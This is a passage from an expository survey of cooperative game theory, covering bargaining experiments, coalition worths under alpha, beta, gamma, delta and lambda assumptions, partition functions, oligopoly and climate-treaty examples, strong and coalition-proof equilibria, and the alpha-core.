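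More open communication seems to help groups use the whole total. Diermeier, Swaab and colleagues (2008) found that restricting communication channels reduced both trust and efficiency. Shinoda and Funaki found that although participants sent few messages, a public chat window made the grand coalition more likely, lowered A's earnings and raised those of B and C. A rule can therefore raise the group's earnings but leave the strongest player worse off. Murnighan and Roth (1977) studied how messages and the announcement of payoff decisions affect the division, and Selten's theory of equal-division bounds predicted their results.

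### Why people depart from the core

Experimenters can separate fairness from bargaining power by asking people who have nothing to gain. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2013), 89 participants divided money among three others after learning what each coalition was worth. Their average recommendations were almost exactly a weighted average of the Shapley value (38%) and the equal split (62%). In a glove market worth 40 dollars, this formula gives the left-glove owner about 18 dollars and the two right-glove owners about 11 each, while the core gives the left-glove owner all 40.

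If bargainers in Leng's experiment had followed the same formula, they would have chosen about (54, 52, 44) both when the pairs were strong (worth 130, 90 and 80) and when they were weak (worth 90, 50 and 40). They chose a fairly similar division when the pairs were weak. But when the pairs were strong, C received only about 22, which this kind of fairness cannot explain. The comparison is rough because the participants and stakes differed, but it suggests that a preference for equality matters most when no coalition has a strong reason to object.

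Equal splits can also result from confusion about who has more bargaining power. Ali, Bernheim and Palfrey (2025) varied the complexity of a game of legislative bargaining. As bargaining power became harder to identify, proposers moved towards equal division. A fair-minded proposer would choose an equal split even in a simple game, so varying the complexity helps to separate confusion from fairness.

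Experience reduces this kind of difficulty. Shinoda and Funaki saw many equal three-way splits in early rounds, and larger differences later as B and C competed for A. In Leng's game where the only core division was (90, 40, 20), the average division in the grand coalition was (77, 43, 29) over all periods and (85, 39, 26) in the second half. Short experiments may therefore underestimate support for the core. But playing repeatedly with the same people can have the opposite effect, because players can reward generosity and punish greed.

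Funaki and colleagues explain why pairs form so often by adding a bargaining cost to von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets. A three-person agreement needs one more acceptance than a two-person agreement, and a player who holds out for a slightly better offer risks being left out. Leng found that bargaining ended soonest in the games with empty cores and tended to take longer when grand coalitions were common. This fits the explanation, but bargaining may also end sooner in games with strong pairs because players have simpler options. A more direct test would change the cost of delay while keeping v, the communication rules and the players' experience the same.

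### What an announced worth can test

An experiment with announced worths can test whether people notice profitable coalitions and whether competition pushes their shares towards the core, but not whether business partners would know v. Shinoda and Funaki's software also enforced every agreement and paid each pair its worth, regardless of what the excluded player wanted. Their participants earned about 13 dollars on average, so the results may not apply to partners with large investments at stake.

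A first agreement in the core does not show that the agreement would last. Shinoda and Funaki ended the round as soon as a coalition agreed, so their experiment could not test whether the agreement was stable. Tremewan and Vanberg's experiment, which used continuous payments, is better suited to this question because players could change the division between payments. However, their game fixed what a majority could obtain, whereas the profit of firms that leave a larger group may depend on how the others respond.

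## How strategies determine what a coalition is worth

If two of three firms in a market form a cartel, their profit depends on how much the third firm produces. To say what the pair is worth, we therefore need an assumption about how the third firm will behave. Depending on that assumption, the core for the same market can contain every nonnegative division or none.

### Three firms in one market

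Suppose three identical firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. If their total output is Q, the price is a − Q, or 0 if that is negative. Each unit costs c to make, and a − c = 12. As long as the price is positive, a firm that produces q makes a profit of q(12 − Q).

If the other firms produce r in total, a firm's best choice is q = (12 − r)/2. When m sellers compete independently, each produces 12/(m + 1) and earns 144/(m + 1)² in the only Nash equilibrium. Three separate firms thus each produce 3 units and earn 9. If all three act together, they produce only 6 units in total and earn a combined 36.

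When two of the three firms merge, they become one seller facing the third. Their unit cost stays the same, so they gain only by restricting output to keep the price up. The third firm also benefits from the higher price, which is an example of an externality.

### What a coalition can guarantee

In a general strategic game, the payoff uᵢ of each player depends on everyone's strategies. Let a be a joint strategy of the coalition S and b a joint strategy of the outsiders. The most cautious assumption is that the outsiders will do whatever hurts S most. The alpha worth is the largest total that S can guarantee against them:

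vᵅ(S) = maxₐ min_b Σ uᵢ(a, b),

where the sum runs over the members of S. The beta worth reverses the order:

vᵝ(S) = min_b maxₐ Σ uᵢ(a, b).

The beta worth of S is the largest total that the outsiders cannot stop S from getting. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, explains that the strategy S needs may depend on what the outsiders do, whereas the alpha worth requires one strategy that works against everything they do. The outsiders still do their worst under the beta assumption, though some later papers describe it as optimistic. The only advantage S gains is knowing their strategy when it chooses its own.

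The order in which players commit can matter a lot when they cannot randomise. Suppose one vendor owns a stall, another owns the goods, and they can sell in either of two towns. Together they earn 40 if they go to the same town and a rival goes to the other, and nothing otherwise. If the vendors have to commit first, they can guarantee only 0 because the rival can follow them, but if the rival has to commit first, they can always earn 40.

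The difference disappears when the players can choose at random. The vendors can toss a coin and both go to the town it selects, which earns them 20 on average wherever the rival goes. A rival who also tosses a coin can prevent them from averaging more than that. The vendors must share one coin, because if each tossed their own, they would meet in the town without the rival only a quarter of the time. They would then average 10, and no other way of randomising independently would guarantee them a higher average.

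Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the alpha and beta worths are equal when S and the outsiders can each randomise over their joint plans. Let A_kl be the total that S earns when it uses plan k and they use plan l. By choosing its plans with probabilities p_k, S guarantees an expected total of at least w when Σ p_k A_kl ≥ w for every l. The alpha worth is the largest such w, and finding it is a linear programme. The dual programme finds the beta worth, which is the smallest w for which the outsiders can choose probabilities r_l with Σ r_l A_kl ≤ w for every k. The two values are equal by linear programming duality.

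The theorem applies whenever each player has finitely many strategies, coalitions can randomise jointly and members can make transfers. Kaneko and Wooders describe this situation as a zero-sum game between S and everyone else, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Transfers are essential because they give the members of S a shared interest in their total payoff. Aumann shows that without transfers the two approaches can differ even with three players.

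### Threats that hurt both sides

The three-firm market has infinitely many possible outputs, but we can find its alpha and beta worths directly. The firms outside a coalition of one or two can produce 12 units, which brings the price down to cost even if the coalition sells nothing. The coalition then does best to produce nothing, so its worth is 0 under both definitions. The core therefore contains every division of 36 in which no firm gets a negative amount, including (36, 0, 0).

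The threat behind this division is hard to believe. If firms 2 and 3 leave and form a pair, firm 1 can keep them from earning anything only by flooding the market, which would leave firm 1 with nothing too. If it competed normally, it would earn 16. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, call the assumption that outsiders behave this way "bloodthirsty". In their example of two competing firms, the alpha core allows one firm to receive nothing, although that firm could break off negotiations and earn its usual competitive profit.

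An outsider also needs enough capacity to carry out the threat. If no firm could make more than 6 units, one outsider could not bring the price down to cost, and a pair could guarantee itself 9. The core would then exclude any division that gave one firm more than 27.

Assuming that outsiders are hostile makes more sense in a zero-sum game, where they gain whatever the coalition loses. Chan (2024) writes in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* that von Neumann and Morgenstern concentrated on such games. To cover other games, they added a fictitious player whose payoff cancels out everyone else's total. Chan argues that basing a coalition's worth on the worst case is too pessimistic outside zero-sum games.

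### Outsiders who pursue their own interests

Under the gamma assumption, the outsiders stop cooperating with one another and each acts in their own interest. We look for a strategy profile in which S maximises the total payoff of its members, given what the outsiders do, and each outsider j maximises uⱼ, given what everyone else does. If a* is such a profile, then

vᵞ(S) = Σ uᵢ(a*),

with the sum again over the members of S.

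Under the delta assumption, the outsiders stay together and maximise their own total, Σ uⱼ. The worth vᵟ(S) is the total payoff of S in the resulting equilibrium between the two coalitions. If either assumption gives several equilibria, a common convention is to use the one best for S. Both assumptions come from *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (Hart and Kurz, 1983).

For the three firms, the gamma worth of a single firm is 9, because it faces two separate rivals. A pair faces one rival and is worth 144/3² = 16. The core consists of all divisions of 36 that give each firm at least 9. Any two firms then get at least 18, which is more than the 16 they are worth as a pair. Equal shares of 12 are in the core, and so is (18, 9, 9).

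The pair's worth of 16 is less than the 18 its members earn as separate firms, so the game is not superadditive. If firms 1 and 2 kept producing 6 units in total and firm 3 kept producing 3, the pair would still earn 18. But while firm 3 produces 3 units, the pair would earn more by cutting its output to 4.5. Firm 3 would then expand, and in equilibrium each side produces 4 units and earns 16.

The gamma core is nonempty for any number of firms in this market, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Cooperative oligopoly games*, show. With n firms, a coalition of s faces n − s separate rivals and is worth 144/(n − s + 2)². Since the firms are interchangeable, it is enough to check that no coalition earns more per member than the whole group. Let k = n − s be the number of outsiders. The condition is then

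(n − k)(k + 2)² ≥ 4n.

The left side minus the right side equals k[(n − k)(k + 4) − 4], which is never negative because n − k is at least 1.

Under the delta assumption, a firm that leaves the group of three faces a merged pair and earns 16 instead of 9. Giving each of the three firms 16 would take 48, but they have only 36, so the core is empty. It stays empty with more firms, because a single deviator still faces one rival and earns 16, while an equal share of the 36 becomes smaller.

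The three claims also rest on incompatible expectations, because each firm expects the other two to stay together. If all three left, each would earn only 9. The delta assumption can still be used, since a core condition concerns one deviation at a time. Its plausibility depends on whether the other two firms would stay together after one leaves.

### A worth for every arrangement

We can record what each coalition earns for every way the outsiders might organise themselves, instead of choosing one assumption about them. A partition function does this by assigning a worth V(S, π) to each coalition S in each partition π of the players that contains S. The ordinary characteristic function is the special case in which the worth of S does not depend on how the outsiders are arranged. Thrall and Lucas (1963) introduced partition functions in *N‐person games in partition function form* and worked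 out the theory for games with up to three players.

For the three firms, the partition function is as follows. The two other ways to form a pair give the same figures.

| Partition | What each coalition earns |
|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 36 |
| {1}, {2, 3} | 16 for firm 1 and 16 for the pair |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 9 for each firm |

Chan derives such a table from a strategic game by treating each coalition in a partition as one player who controls its members' strategies and receives the sum of their payoffs. Solving the resulting game for each partition gives the worth of every coalition in it. This works only if each of these games has a solution and, when a game has several, they all give the same payoffs.

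Chan also proves that every strictly superadditive partition function, meaning one in which any two coalitions gain by merging, results from Nash equilibrium in some strategic game. Some partition functions that are not strictly superadditive also arise this way, such as the one in the three-firm table, where two firms lose by merging.

Firm 1's gamma worth comes from the last row of the table and its delta worth from the middle row, so neither alone shows that firm 1 gains 7 when its rivals merge. The alpha worth of 0 is not in the table, because a coalition maximising its own profit would not flood the market.

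A partition function doesn't determine a core by itself. We still need to say which row a coalition expects if it leaves.

### Climate treaties and the case for gamma

Tulkens and Chander (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, adopt the gamma assumption for treaties on pollution that crosses borders. Every country benefits when any country cuts its emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cutting to others. They prove that the gamma core is nonempty by constructing a treaty that belongs to it, in which the countries choose the emissions that maximise their total welfare. The treaty reimburses each country for its additional costs and charges it a share of the total of these costs, in proportion to the damage that one more unit of pollution would cause it.

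Suppose that cutting emissions by x units costs any of three countries x²/2, and that each unit cut anywhere reduces damage by 1 in country 1, 2 in country 2 and 3 in country 3. Acting alone, each country cuts until one more unit would cost as much as it saves that country, so they cut 1, 2 and 3 units respectively. Acting together, they count the total saving of 6 per unit, so each cuts 6 units.

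The treaty therefore brings 12 more units of cuts, which are worth 72 and cost 47. Country 1 bears 17.5 of this cost at home but owes only one sixth of the 47, about 7.8, so it receives about 9.7 in transfers. After transfers, the three countries gain about 4.2, 8.3 and 12.5 compared with no treaty.

If country 1 leaves and the other two stop cooperating, it loses its whole gain of 4.2. But if countries 2 and 3 keep cooperating, they cut 5 units each, instead of 2 and 3. Country 1 then gains 5 from the 5 additional units at no cost, which is more than it gains under the treaty. So the treaty is in the gamma core, but a country that expects the others to stay together has a reason to leave.

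The economist Scott Barrett objected that a threat to stop cooperating if a country leaves isn't credible. In the example, countries 2 and 3 would still gain 6.5 by cooperating after country 1 left, and they would lose this if they carried out the threat. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, reply that such a threat is rational for countries that look ahead. If it keeps country 1 in the treaty, countries 2 and 3 together gain about 20.8 instead of 6.5. Chander and Tulkens accept that the remaining countries might tolerate the departure of an unimportant country, but consider this irrational when the departing country has a lot of emissions to cut or contributes a large share of the costs.

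That explains why countries 2 and 3 would want to make the threat, but not fully why they would carry it out. Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, offers a more complete justification, in which coalitions are farsighted and can merge or break apart freely. The remaining countries might then separate temporarily to bring everyone back. Real governments seem unlikely to give up useful cooperation for this purpose, particularly if they couldn't be sure the departing country would return.

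Other economists test whether a treaty is internally stable, meaning that no member would gain by leaving if all the others kept cooperating. This is the delta condition for single players. Chander and Tulkens criticise it for legitimising free riding. The dispute matters less in the climate example, because another division of the same total passes both tests. If countries 1, 2 and 3 gained 5.5, 9 and 10.5, none could do better by leaving, even if the others stayed together.

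In the market with three firms, no such compromise exists because each firm could earn 16 if the other two stayed together, and there is not enough money to give all three that much.

Eric Maskin made a different objection in a 2003 address. In his model of bargaining with externalities, players can break off communication with one another, and the grand coalition does not form. Chander and Tulkens answer that this assumption may already imply that the grand coalition does not form. They report that Maskin agreed it would form in his example if players could not break off communication.

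### Would the outsiders really separate?

Ray and Vohra try to derive the outsiders' behaviour instead of assuming it. In their model, coalitions can split but never merge again, and players look ahead to the arrangement in which the splitting will stop. A coalition leaves only if it would be better off in such an arrangement.

For three firms, this supports the gamma assumption. If firm 1 leaves, firms 2 and 3 have 16 to share, so at least one of them gets 8 or less. That firm can also leave and earn 9 on its own. Firm 1 should expect its rivals to separate, which makes leaving worth only 9, less than the 12 each firm gets if all three stay together and share equally.

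With five firms, the same reasoning gives a different answer. An equal share of 36 is 7.2. If one firm leaves, the other four earn 16 if they stay together, or 4 each, but they can do better by splitting into two pairs. The market then has three sellers who earn 9 each, so each firm in a pair gets 4.5.

These pairs hold together. If a firm left its pair, the market would have four sellers, each earning 5.76. The members of the other pair would get only 2.88 each on average, so one of them would leave too. All five firms would then be separate and earn 4 each. A firm in a pair can foresee this, so it prefers to stay and keep its 4.5.

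The firm that left the group of five thus ends up with 9. Any division of 36 among five firms gives at least one of them 7.2 or less, so that firm gains by leaving and full cooperation breaks down. Ray and Vohra find that the outcome must be inefficient with five, six, seven or eight firms, but that an efficient agreement is possible with up to four firms, and again with nine.

The gamma core contains the equal split in all these cases, so it can make cooperation look more stable than it is when outsiders have good reasons to form smaller groups. But the breakdown depends on the rule against merging again. The five firms in the final arrangement earn only 27 in total, and they could all gain by reopening negotiations. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that extending the theory to allow new mergers is difficult.

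### A coalition that moves first

Sergio Currarini and Marco Marini proposed the lambda assumption, under which the deviating coalition commits to a strategy before the outsiders respond individually. Economists call a firm in this position a Stackelberg leader. If two firms commit to producing q in total, the third firm's best response is to produce (12 − q)/2. The pair then earns q(12 − q)/2, which reaches its maximum of 18 at q = 6. Committing lets the pair keep its earlier output without being tempted to reduce it.

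If a single firm moves first and produces q, its two rivals each produce (12 − q)/3. The first mover earns q(12 − q)/3, which is at most 12. The core conditions now require every firm to get at least 12 from a total of 36, so only equal shares are stable. With n firms, the same calculation shows that a coalition of s firms is worth 36/(n − s + 1), so a single firm can always earn its equal share of 36/n.

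If the outsiders have exactly one equilibrium response to each strategy of a coalition S, then S gets at least its gamma worth by moving first, because it can choose its gamma strategy and the outsiders will respond as before. The gamma worth is at least as large as the beta worth, because the gamma worth comes from S's best response to some strategy of the outsiders, while the beta worth comes from its best response to the one that is worst for S. Larger worths leave fewer stable divisions, so the lambda core is contained in the gamma core, the gamma core in the beta core, and the beta core in the alpha core.

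Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024), in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*, drop the requirement that the outsiders have a unique response. When the outsiders have several equilibria, the coalition assumes they will play the one that is best for it. Chakrabarti and his coauthors prove that this generalised core is nonempty for certain separable games, in which each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only one player's strategy. The game must also have a Nash equilibrium that maximises the sum of all players' payoffs, and the separate terms must satisfy further conditions.

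This result covers fewer interesting cases than it may appear. The proof shows that, under these conditions, v(N) equals the sum of what each player could obtain by leaving alone. Cooperation then creates no surplus to divide, and the core contains only the allocation that gives each player that amount.

One of their applications also shows how much the core can depend on which equilibrium is chosen. Each player i chooses a number aᵢ between 0 and 1 and receives aᵢ² − aᵢ plus the average of the others' choices. Whatever the others do, 0 and 1 are both best for player i, but everyone else is better off if i chooses 1. A deviating coalition that expects outsiders to choose 1 is worth 1 per member, and the only core outcome is for everyone to choose 1 and receive 1. If deviators instead expected outsiders to choose 0, a single player would be worth 0, and the core would contain many other divisions.

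In less special games, the advantage of moving first can easily leave the core empty. Chakrabarti and colleagues give an example with two players who each choose an output between 0 and 1. Each player's price is 1 minus their own output minus twice the other's. Whoever moves first can earn ¼ by producing ½, which leaves the other no profitable output. But the two can earn at most ¼ together, so they cannot both receive what they would get by moving first.

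### Uncertainty about the outsiders

A coalition may not know how the outsiders will organise themselves, and this can be hard to work out when there are many of them. Ten outsiders can form almost 116,000 arrangements. In their 2011 paper, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos assume that a coalition treats every arrangement as equally likely.

If one of the three firms leaves, it expects its rivals to merge with probability ½, and it has to choose its output q without knowing whether they will. The rivals produce (12 − q)/2 in total if they merge and 2(12 − q)/3 if they stay separate, so the firm expects them to produce 7(12 − q)/12. In equilibrium it produces about 3.53 units and expects to earn about 12.46. This is slightly more than the 12 it would get from an equal split, so the core is empty.

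The core remains empty with up to ten firms and is nonempty with eleven or more. With ten firms, a single deviator expects about 3.63, slightly more than the equal share of 3.60, while with eleven it expects about 3.25, slightly less than the equal share of about 3.27. As the number of firms grows, most arrangements of the outsiders contain many competing groups, so a deviator's expected payoff falls faster than the equal share.

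Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, allow a coalition to assign any probabilities to the possible arrangements. Its worth is the average of the corresponding entries in the partition function, weighted by these probabilities. A firm that leaves the group of three and expects its rivals to merge with probability p is worth

9(1 − p) + 16p = 9 + 7p.

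The gamma assumption is p = 0 and the delta assumption is p = 1. Equal shares are stable if 9 + 7p is at most 12, that is, if p is at most 3/7. The core is empty if all three firms think a merger is more likely than that. At even odds, the firm expects 12.5 instead of the 12.46 in the earlier model, because here it can adjust its output to the arrangement that forms.

For larger games with identical players, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos give conditions on beliefs that keep the core nonempty. If a coalition benefits when outsiders merge, its members must consider large mergers sufficiently unlikely as the number of players grows. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos justify this by the difficulty of coordinating many people. But their precise condition requires the coalition's expected worth to fall to at most n/(n + 1) of its previous value when an (n + 1)th player arrives. An equal share of a fixed total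 falls to exactly that fraction, so the condition comes close to assuming that leaving never becomes more attractive than staying.

The players' beliefs may also differ from what the outsiders would do. With three firms, a firm that is certain the other two would merge will leave, although Ray and Vohra's reasoning implies that those two would separate. Such a core contains the agreements that no coalition expects to gain by leaving, and mistaken expectations can break up an agreement that everyone would have done better to keep.

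## Coalitions that deviate from a strategy profile

When firms can pay one another, a cartel can make every member better off by raising their total profit. Without side payments, the players agree on a strategy profile instead of a division of money, and a coalition has a beneficial deviation only if a joint change of strategy raises every member's payoff.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard test case. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

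| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players prefer mutual cooperation.

### Strong equilibrium

Let s be a strategy profile, and let b be the part of it that the players outside S use. The profile is a strong equilibrium if no coalition S has a joint strategy a with

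uᵢ(a, b) > uᵢ(s) for every i in S.

In a strong equilibrium, no coalition S can make all its members better off by changing their strategies while the players outside S keep theirs. Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1959, in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games*. When S is a single player, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. For the grand coalition, it means that no other profile gives everyone more.

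The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium. Both players would gain 2 by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and in every other profile a player who cooperates would gain by defecting. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) prove in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* that randomising doesn't help, even if the players base their choices on a shared lottery. A player who cooperates with any positive probability would do better by always defecting, which leaves only mutual defection.

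Liu and colleagues instead propose minimising the incentive to deviate. They look for the joint lottery that minimises the largest average gain per member that any coalition could get by deviating, much as the per-member version of the least core does for divisions of money. Such a lottery always exists. With the payoffs above, the players toss a coin to decide who cooperates while the other defects, and each expects 2.5. Before the toss, either player could gain 0.5 by deciding to defect regardless, and the two could gain 0.5 each by both cooperating. The largest gain per member is 2 at both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This is odd advice, because the least unstable plan always has one player exploiting the other.

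### Deviations that must themselves be stable

Mutual defection fails the test because the players could agree to cooperate. But if nothing binds them to that agreement, each gains by breaking it. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments, so a deviation matters only if it is self-enforcing.

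In *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, Moreno and Wooders (1996) define coalition-proofness by starting with deviations by single players, all of which are self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller coalition within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. A profile is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members.

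Mutual defection passes this test. Neither player can gain by deviating alone, and a joint move to cooperation is not self-enforcing, because either player could then defect and get 5 instead of 3. In any two-player game, a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof if and only if no other Nash equilibrium is better for both players.

In a three-player game, whether a coalition-proof equilibrium exists can depend on whether players can coordinate their random choices. Suppose that each player shows heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 each win a penny from player 3. Otherwise, each of them pays player 3 a penny. Moreno and Wooders show that no coalition-proof equilibrium exists if everyone randomises independently, because players 1 and 2 can always gain by coordinating. If players 1 and 2 toss one coin between them and player 3 tosses another, everyone's expected payoff is 0 and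 no coalition can make all its members better off.

A coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist even when players can coordinate using a shared coin. In the earlier example of three players looking for a partner, player 1 prefers player 2, who prefers player 3, who prefers player 1. Each gets 3 with the preferred partner, 2 with the other and 0 alone. Each player names a partner, and two players who name each other form a pair. Moreno and Wooders prove that this game has no coalition-proof equilibrium. Any pair earns 5 in total, so in any equilibrium the worst-off player, say player 1, expects at most 5/3. Players 1 and 3 can then both gain by pairing up, which gives them 2 and 3 respectively, and neither would gain by deviating further alone.

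This deviation might not last, though. Player 2 is now alone and would join player 1, who prefers player 2. The definition doesn't rule this out, because player 2 does not belong to the deviating pair. A deviation can therefore count as self-enforcing even though one of its members would leave to join an outsider.

*Deriving strong and coalition-proof nash equilibria from an abstract system* (Greenberg, 1989) connects these concepts with the older theory by showing that strong equilibria form the core of an abstract system and that coalition-proof equilibria come from its von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set. For coalition-proof equilibria, as for stable sets of imputations, an objection counts only if it leads to an outcome that is itself stable.

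### The alpha-core

A strategy profile s is in the alpha-core of a game without side payments if no coalition has a deviation that benefits all its members whatever the outsiders do. That is, no coalition S has a joint strategy a such that uᵢ(a, b) > uᵢ(s) for every member i and every joint strategy b of the outsiders.

Mutual cooperation is in the alpha-core. A player who defects from it gets 5 if the other still cooperates but only 1 if the other defects too, so neither player can be sure of gaining alone, and the two cannot both get more than 3. Mutual defection is not in the alpha-core, because both players gain if they switch to cooperation together. A profile in which only one player cooperates is not in it either, because that player gets 0 and could secure at least 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only pure-strategy profile in the alpha-core.

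| Concept | What a deviating coalition expects | Pure profiles that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Strong equilibrium | Outsiders keep their strategies | None |
| Coalition-proof equilibrium | Outsiders keep their strategies, but members may deviate again | Mutual defection |
| Alpha-core | Outsiders may do anything | Mutual cooperation |

Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof and in the alpha-core, because fewer deviations count under those two concepts. But as the example shows, a coalition-proof equilibrium need not be in the alpha-core, and an alpha-core profile need not even be a Nash equilibrium.

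If the players can randomise, the alpha-core also contains unequal outcomes. For example, if player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates a third of the time, player 1 gets about 4.33 and player 2 gets exactly 1, which is the most player 2 can guarantee by defecting.

Side payments enlarge the range further. Each player's alpha worth alone is 1, and the pair's is 6, the largest total in the table. The core is therefore every split of 6 that gives each player at least 1. To reach these splits, both players cooperate and one pays the other up to 2. Without side payments, they can favour player 1 only by letting player 1 defect some of the time, and each such defection lowers the total from 6 to 5.

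### Binding agreements and punishment

The players can escape mutual defection only if a binding agreement holds them both to cooperation afterwards. Strong equilibrium treats agreements rather unevenly, because a coalition's agreement to deviate is binding but any player can abandon the original profile. Coalition-proof equilibrium drops the assumption that agreements to deviate are binding.

The stability of mutual cooperation in the alpha-core depends on the threat that if one player defects, the other will too. In a game played once with simultaneous moves, nobody can react to a defection they haven't seen, so the threat requires a way to respond that the payoff table doesn't include. The threat is still more credible than the firm's threat to flood its own market, because a player facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so carrying out the punishment doesn't lower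 the punisher's payoff.

With side payments, the core requires both the fear of punishment, which keeps each player from defecting, and an enforceable contract, which ensures that the promised payment is made.

Punishment is possible if players can condition their actions on what others do, for instance by offering to cooperate only if the other player does. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) shows that a strong equilibrium in such strategies exists for two players, but gives a three-player game without one.

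Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, uses a binding contract instead. A player who signs it and then defects loses a fixed amount, which nobody else receives. The amount must exceed 2, the most anyone can gain by defecting. If it is 3, a defector gets 2 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of 1 against another defector. Mutual cooperation is then a strong equilibrium, even with side payments, and nobody incurs the penalty. If the contract takes effect only once everyone has signed, signing carries no risk. Fligler extends the result to games with any number of players in which joint cooperation gives the largest total payoff.

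Aumann considered strong equilibrium appropriate for a game played only once, but thought that players in a long series of plays might give up a temporary gain for fear of retaliation. If a finite game is repeated forever, the average payoffs at the strong equilibria of the repeated game are exactly those in the beta-core of the single game. With two players, the beta-core and the alpha-core coincide, so lasting cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be a strong equilibrium.

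### When strong equilibria exist

Nessah and Tian (2009) give sufficient conditions for a strong equilibrium to exist, as well as a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. The sufficient conditions require each player's strategy set to be convex, closed and bounded, and payoffs to be continuous and concave. The main requirement is that the interests of different coalitions are compatible. There must be weights for the members of each coalition such that, for any starting profile x, a single profile z contains a best response for every coalition S. The part of z that belongs to S must maximise the weighted sum of its members' payoffs when the outsiders play as in x.

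A fixed-point theorem then gives a profile that is its own best response in this sense. No coalition can make all its members better off by deviating from this profile, since that would raise the coalition's weighted sum.

The requirement can fail, as in a game where two players each choose a contribution between 0 and 1, which costs the contributor its full amount and gives the other player twice as much. Each player alone prefers to contribute nothing, so the only Nash equilibrium gives both players 0. For this to be a strong equilibrium, contributing nothing would also have to maximize some weighted sum of their payoffs. Player 1 would then need at least twice the weight of player 2, and player 2 at least twice the weight of player 1, which is impossible. The game therefore has no strong equilibrium, since both players would get 1 if they contributed fully.

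If one profile gives every player a higher payoff than any other profile does, it is a strong equilibrium and remains one after small changes in the payoffs. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* therefore overstates the case when it calls it well known that a strong equilibrium "almost never exists". The claim is more accurate for equilibria in which players randomise, since *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) shows that games with a strong equilibrium of this kind are exceptional. Deciding whether a game has a strong equilibrium can also be hard. Liu and colleagues cite Conitzer and Sandholm's result that the problem is NP-complete even for symmetric two-player games.

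### When the alpha-core is nonempty

The alpha-core is nonempty in a much wider range of games. Scarf proved in 1971 that it is nonempty if strategy sets are convex, closed and bounded, and payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave. Quasi-concavity means that if two strategy profiles each give a player at least a given amount, so does any weighted average of them.

The proof uses balanced weights. If every coalition in some balanced collection has a plan that guarantees its members their payoffs in a list x, each player can adopt the average of the strategies that these plans assign to them, weighted by the time they spend in each coalition. For player i, the resulting profile is an average of profiles in which one of i's coalitions carries out its plan. Each of those profiles gives i at least xᵢ, whatever the outsiders do, so their average does too. The grand coalition can therefore provide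 all the payoffs in x, and Scarf's theorem on balanced games without side payments yields a core outcome.

The game of contributions meets these conditions. The profile in which every player contributes fully is in its alpha-core, because a player who contributed less could not be sure of getting more than 0.

The game of looking for a partner does not meet these conditions, and its alpha-core is empty even if the players can draw lots. In every outcome, some player, say player 1, expects less than 2. Player 3 would like to pair with player 1 but is not already certain to do so, because player 1 would then be getting 2. Both can therefore gain by pairing, and player 2 cannot stop them. So the game has no outcome that is stable in any of the three senses.

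The conditions are somewhat different when players can make side payments. According to *The existence of TU α-core in normal form games* (1999), continuous and concave profit functions are enough for the TU α-core to exist in markets where all firms sell the same good. More general games also need a separability condition.

*Non-emptiness of the alpha-core* (Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis, 2025) extends Scarf's theorem to players whose preferences no payoff function can represent. It also shows that a common version of the alpha-core allows punishments that the other players could not carry out. In the paper's example, three people each own one unit of a good, and a person's payoff is their own consumption minus the larger of the other two amounts. If the first person gets nothing and the others get 1.5 each, the first person's payoff is −1.5. If the first person instead consumed their own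 unit, only two units would be left for the others, so the first person's payoff would be at least −1.

But the common version lets the outsiders respond by consuming three units each, more than exists. The first person's guaranteed payoff then falls to −2, so the unequal division counts as stable. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis limit each outsider to what that person could obtain in some coalition smaller than the whole group. Under this rule the unequal division is not stable, and they prove that the smaller core is still nonempty under general conditions.

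### Players who cannot communicate

Players who can neither communicate nor observe one another cannot rely on contracts or punishment, but their choices may still be correlated. If two copies of the same computer program play the prisoner's dilemma, each copy's choice is strong evidence about the other's. Some theories of rational choice, including evidential decision theory, therefore recommend cooperation.

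*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies this idea to a universe so large that it contains many agents who reason alike but have different goals. They are too far apart to affect one another, but they may care about what happens elsewhere. Each could pursue a mixture of everyone's goals and take this decision as evidence that similar agents will do the same.

The players would have to arrive at the same mixture without discussing it. Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining solution might be an obvious choice. It is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over their disagreement payoffs, the payoffs they get without a compromise.

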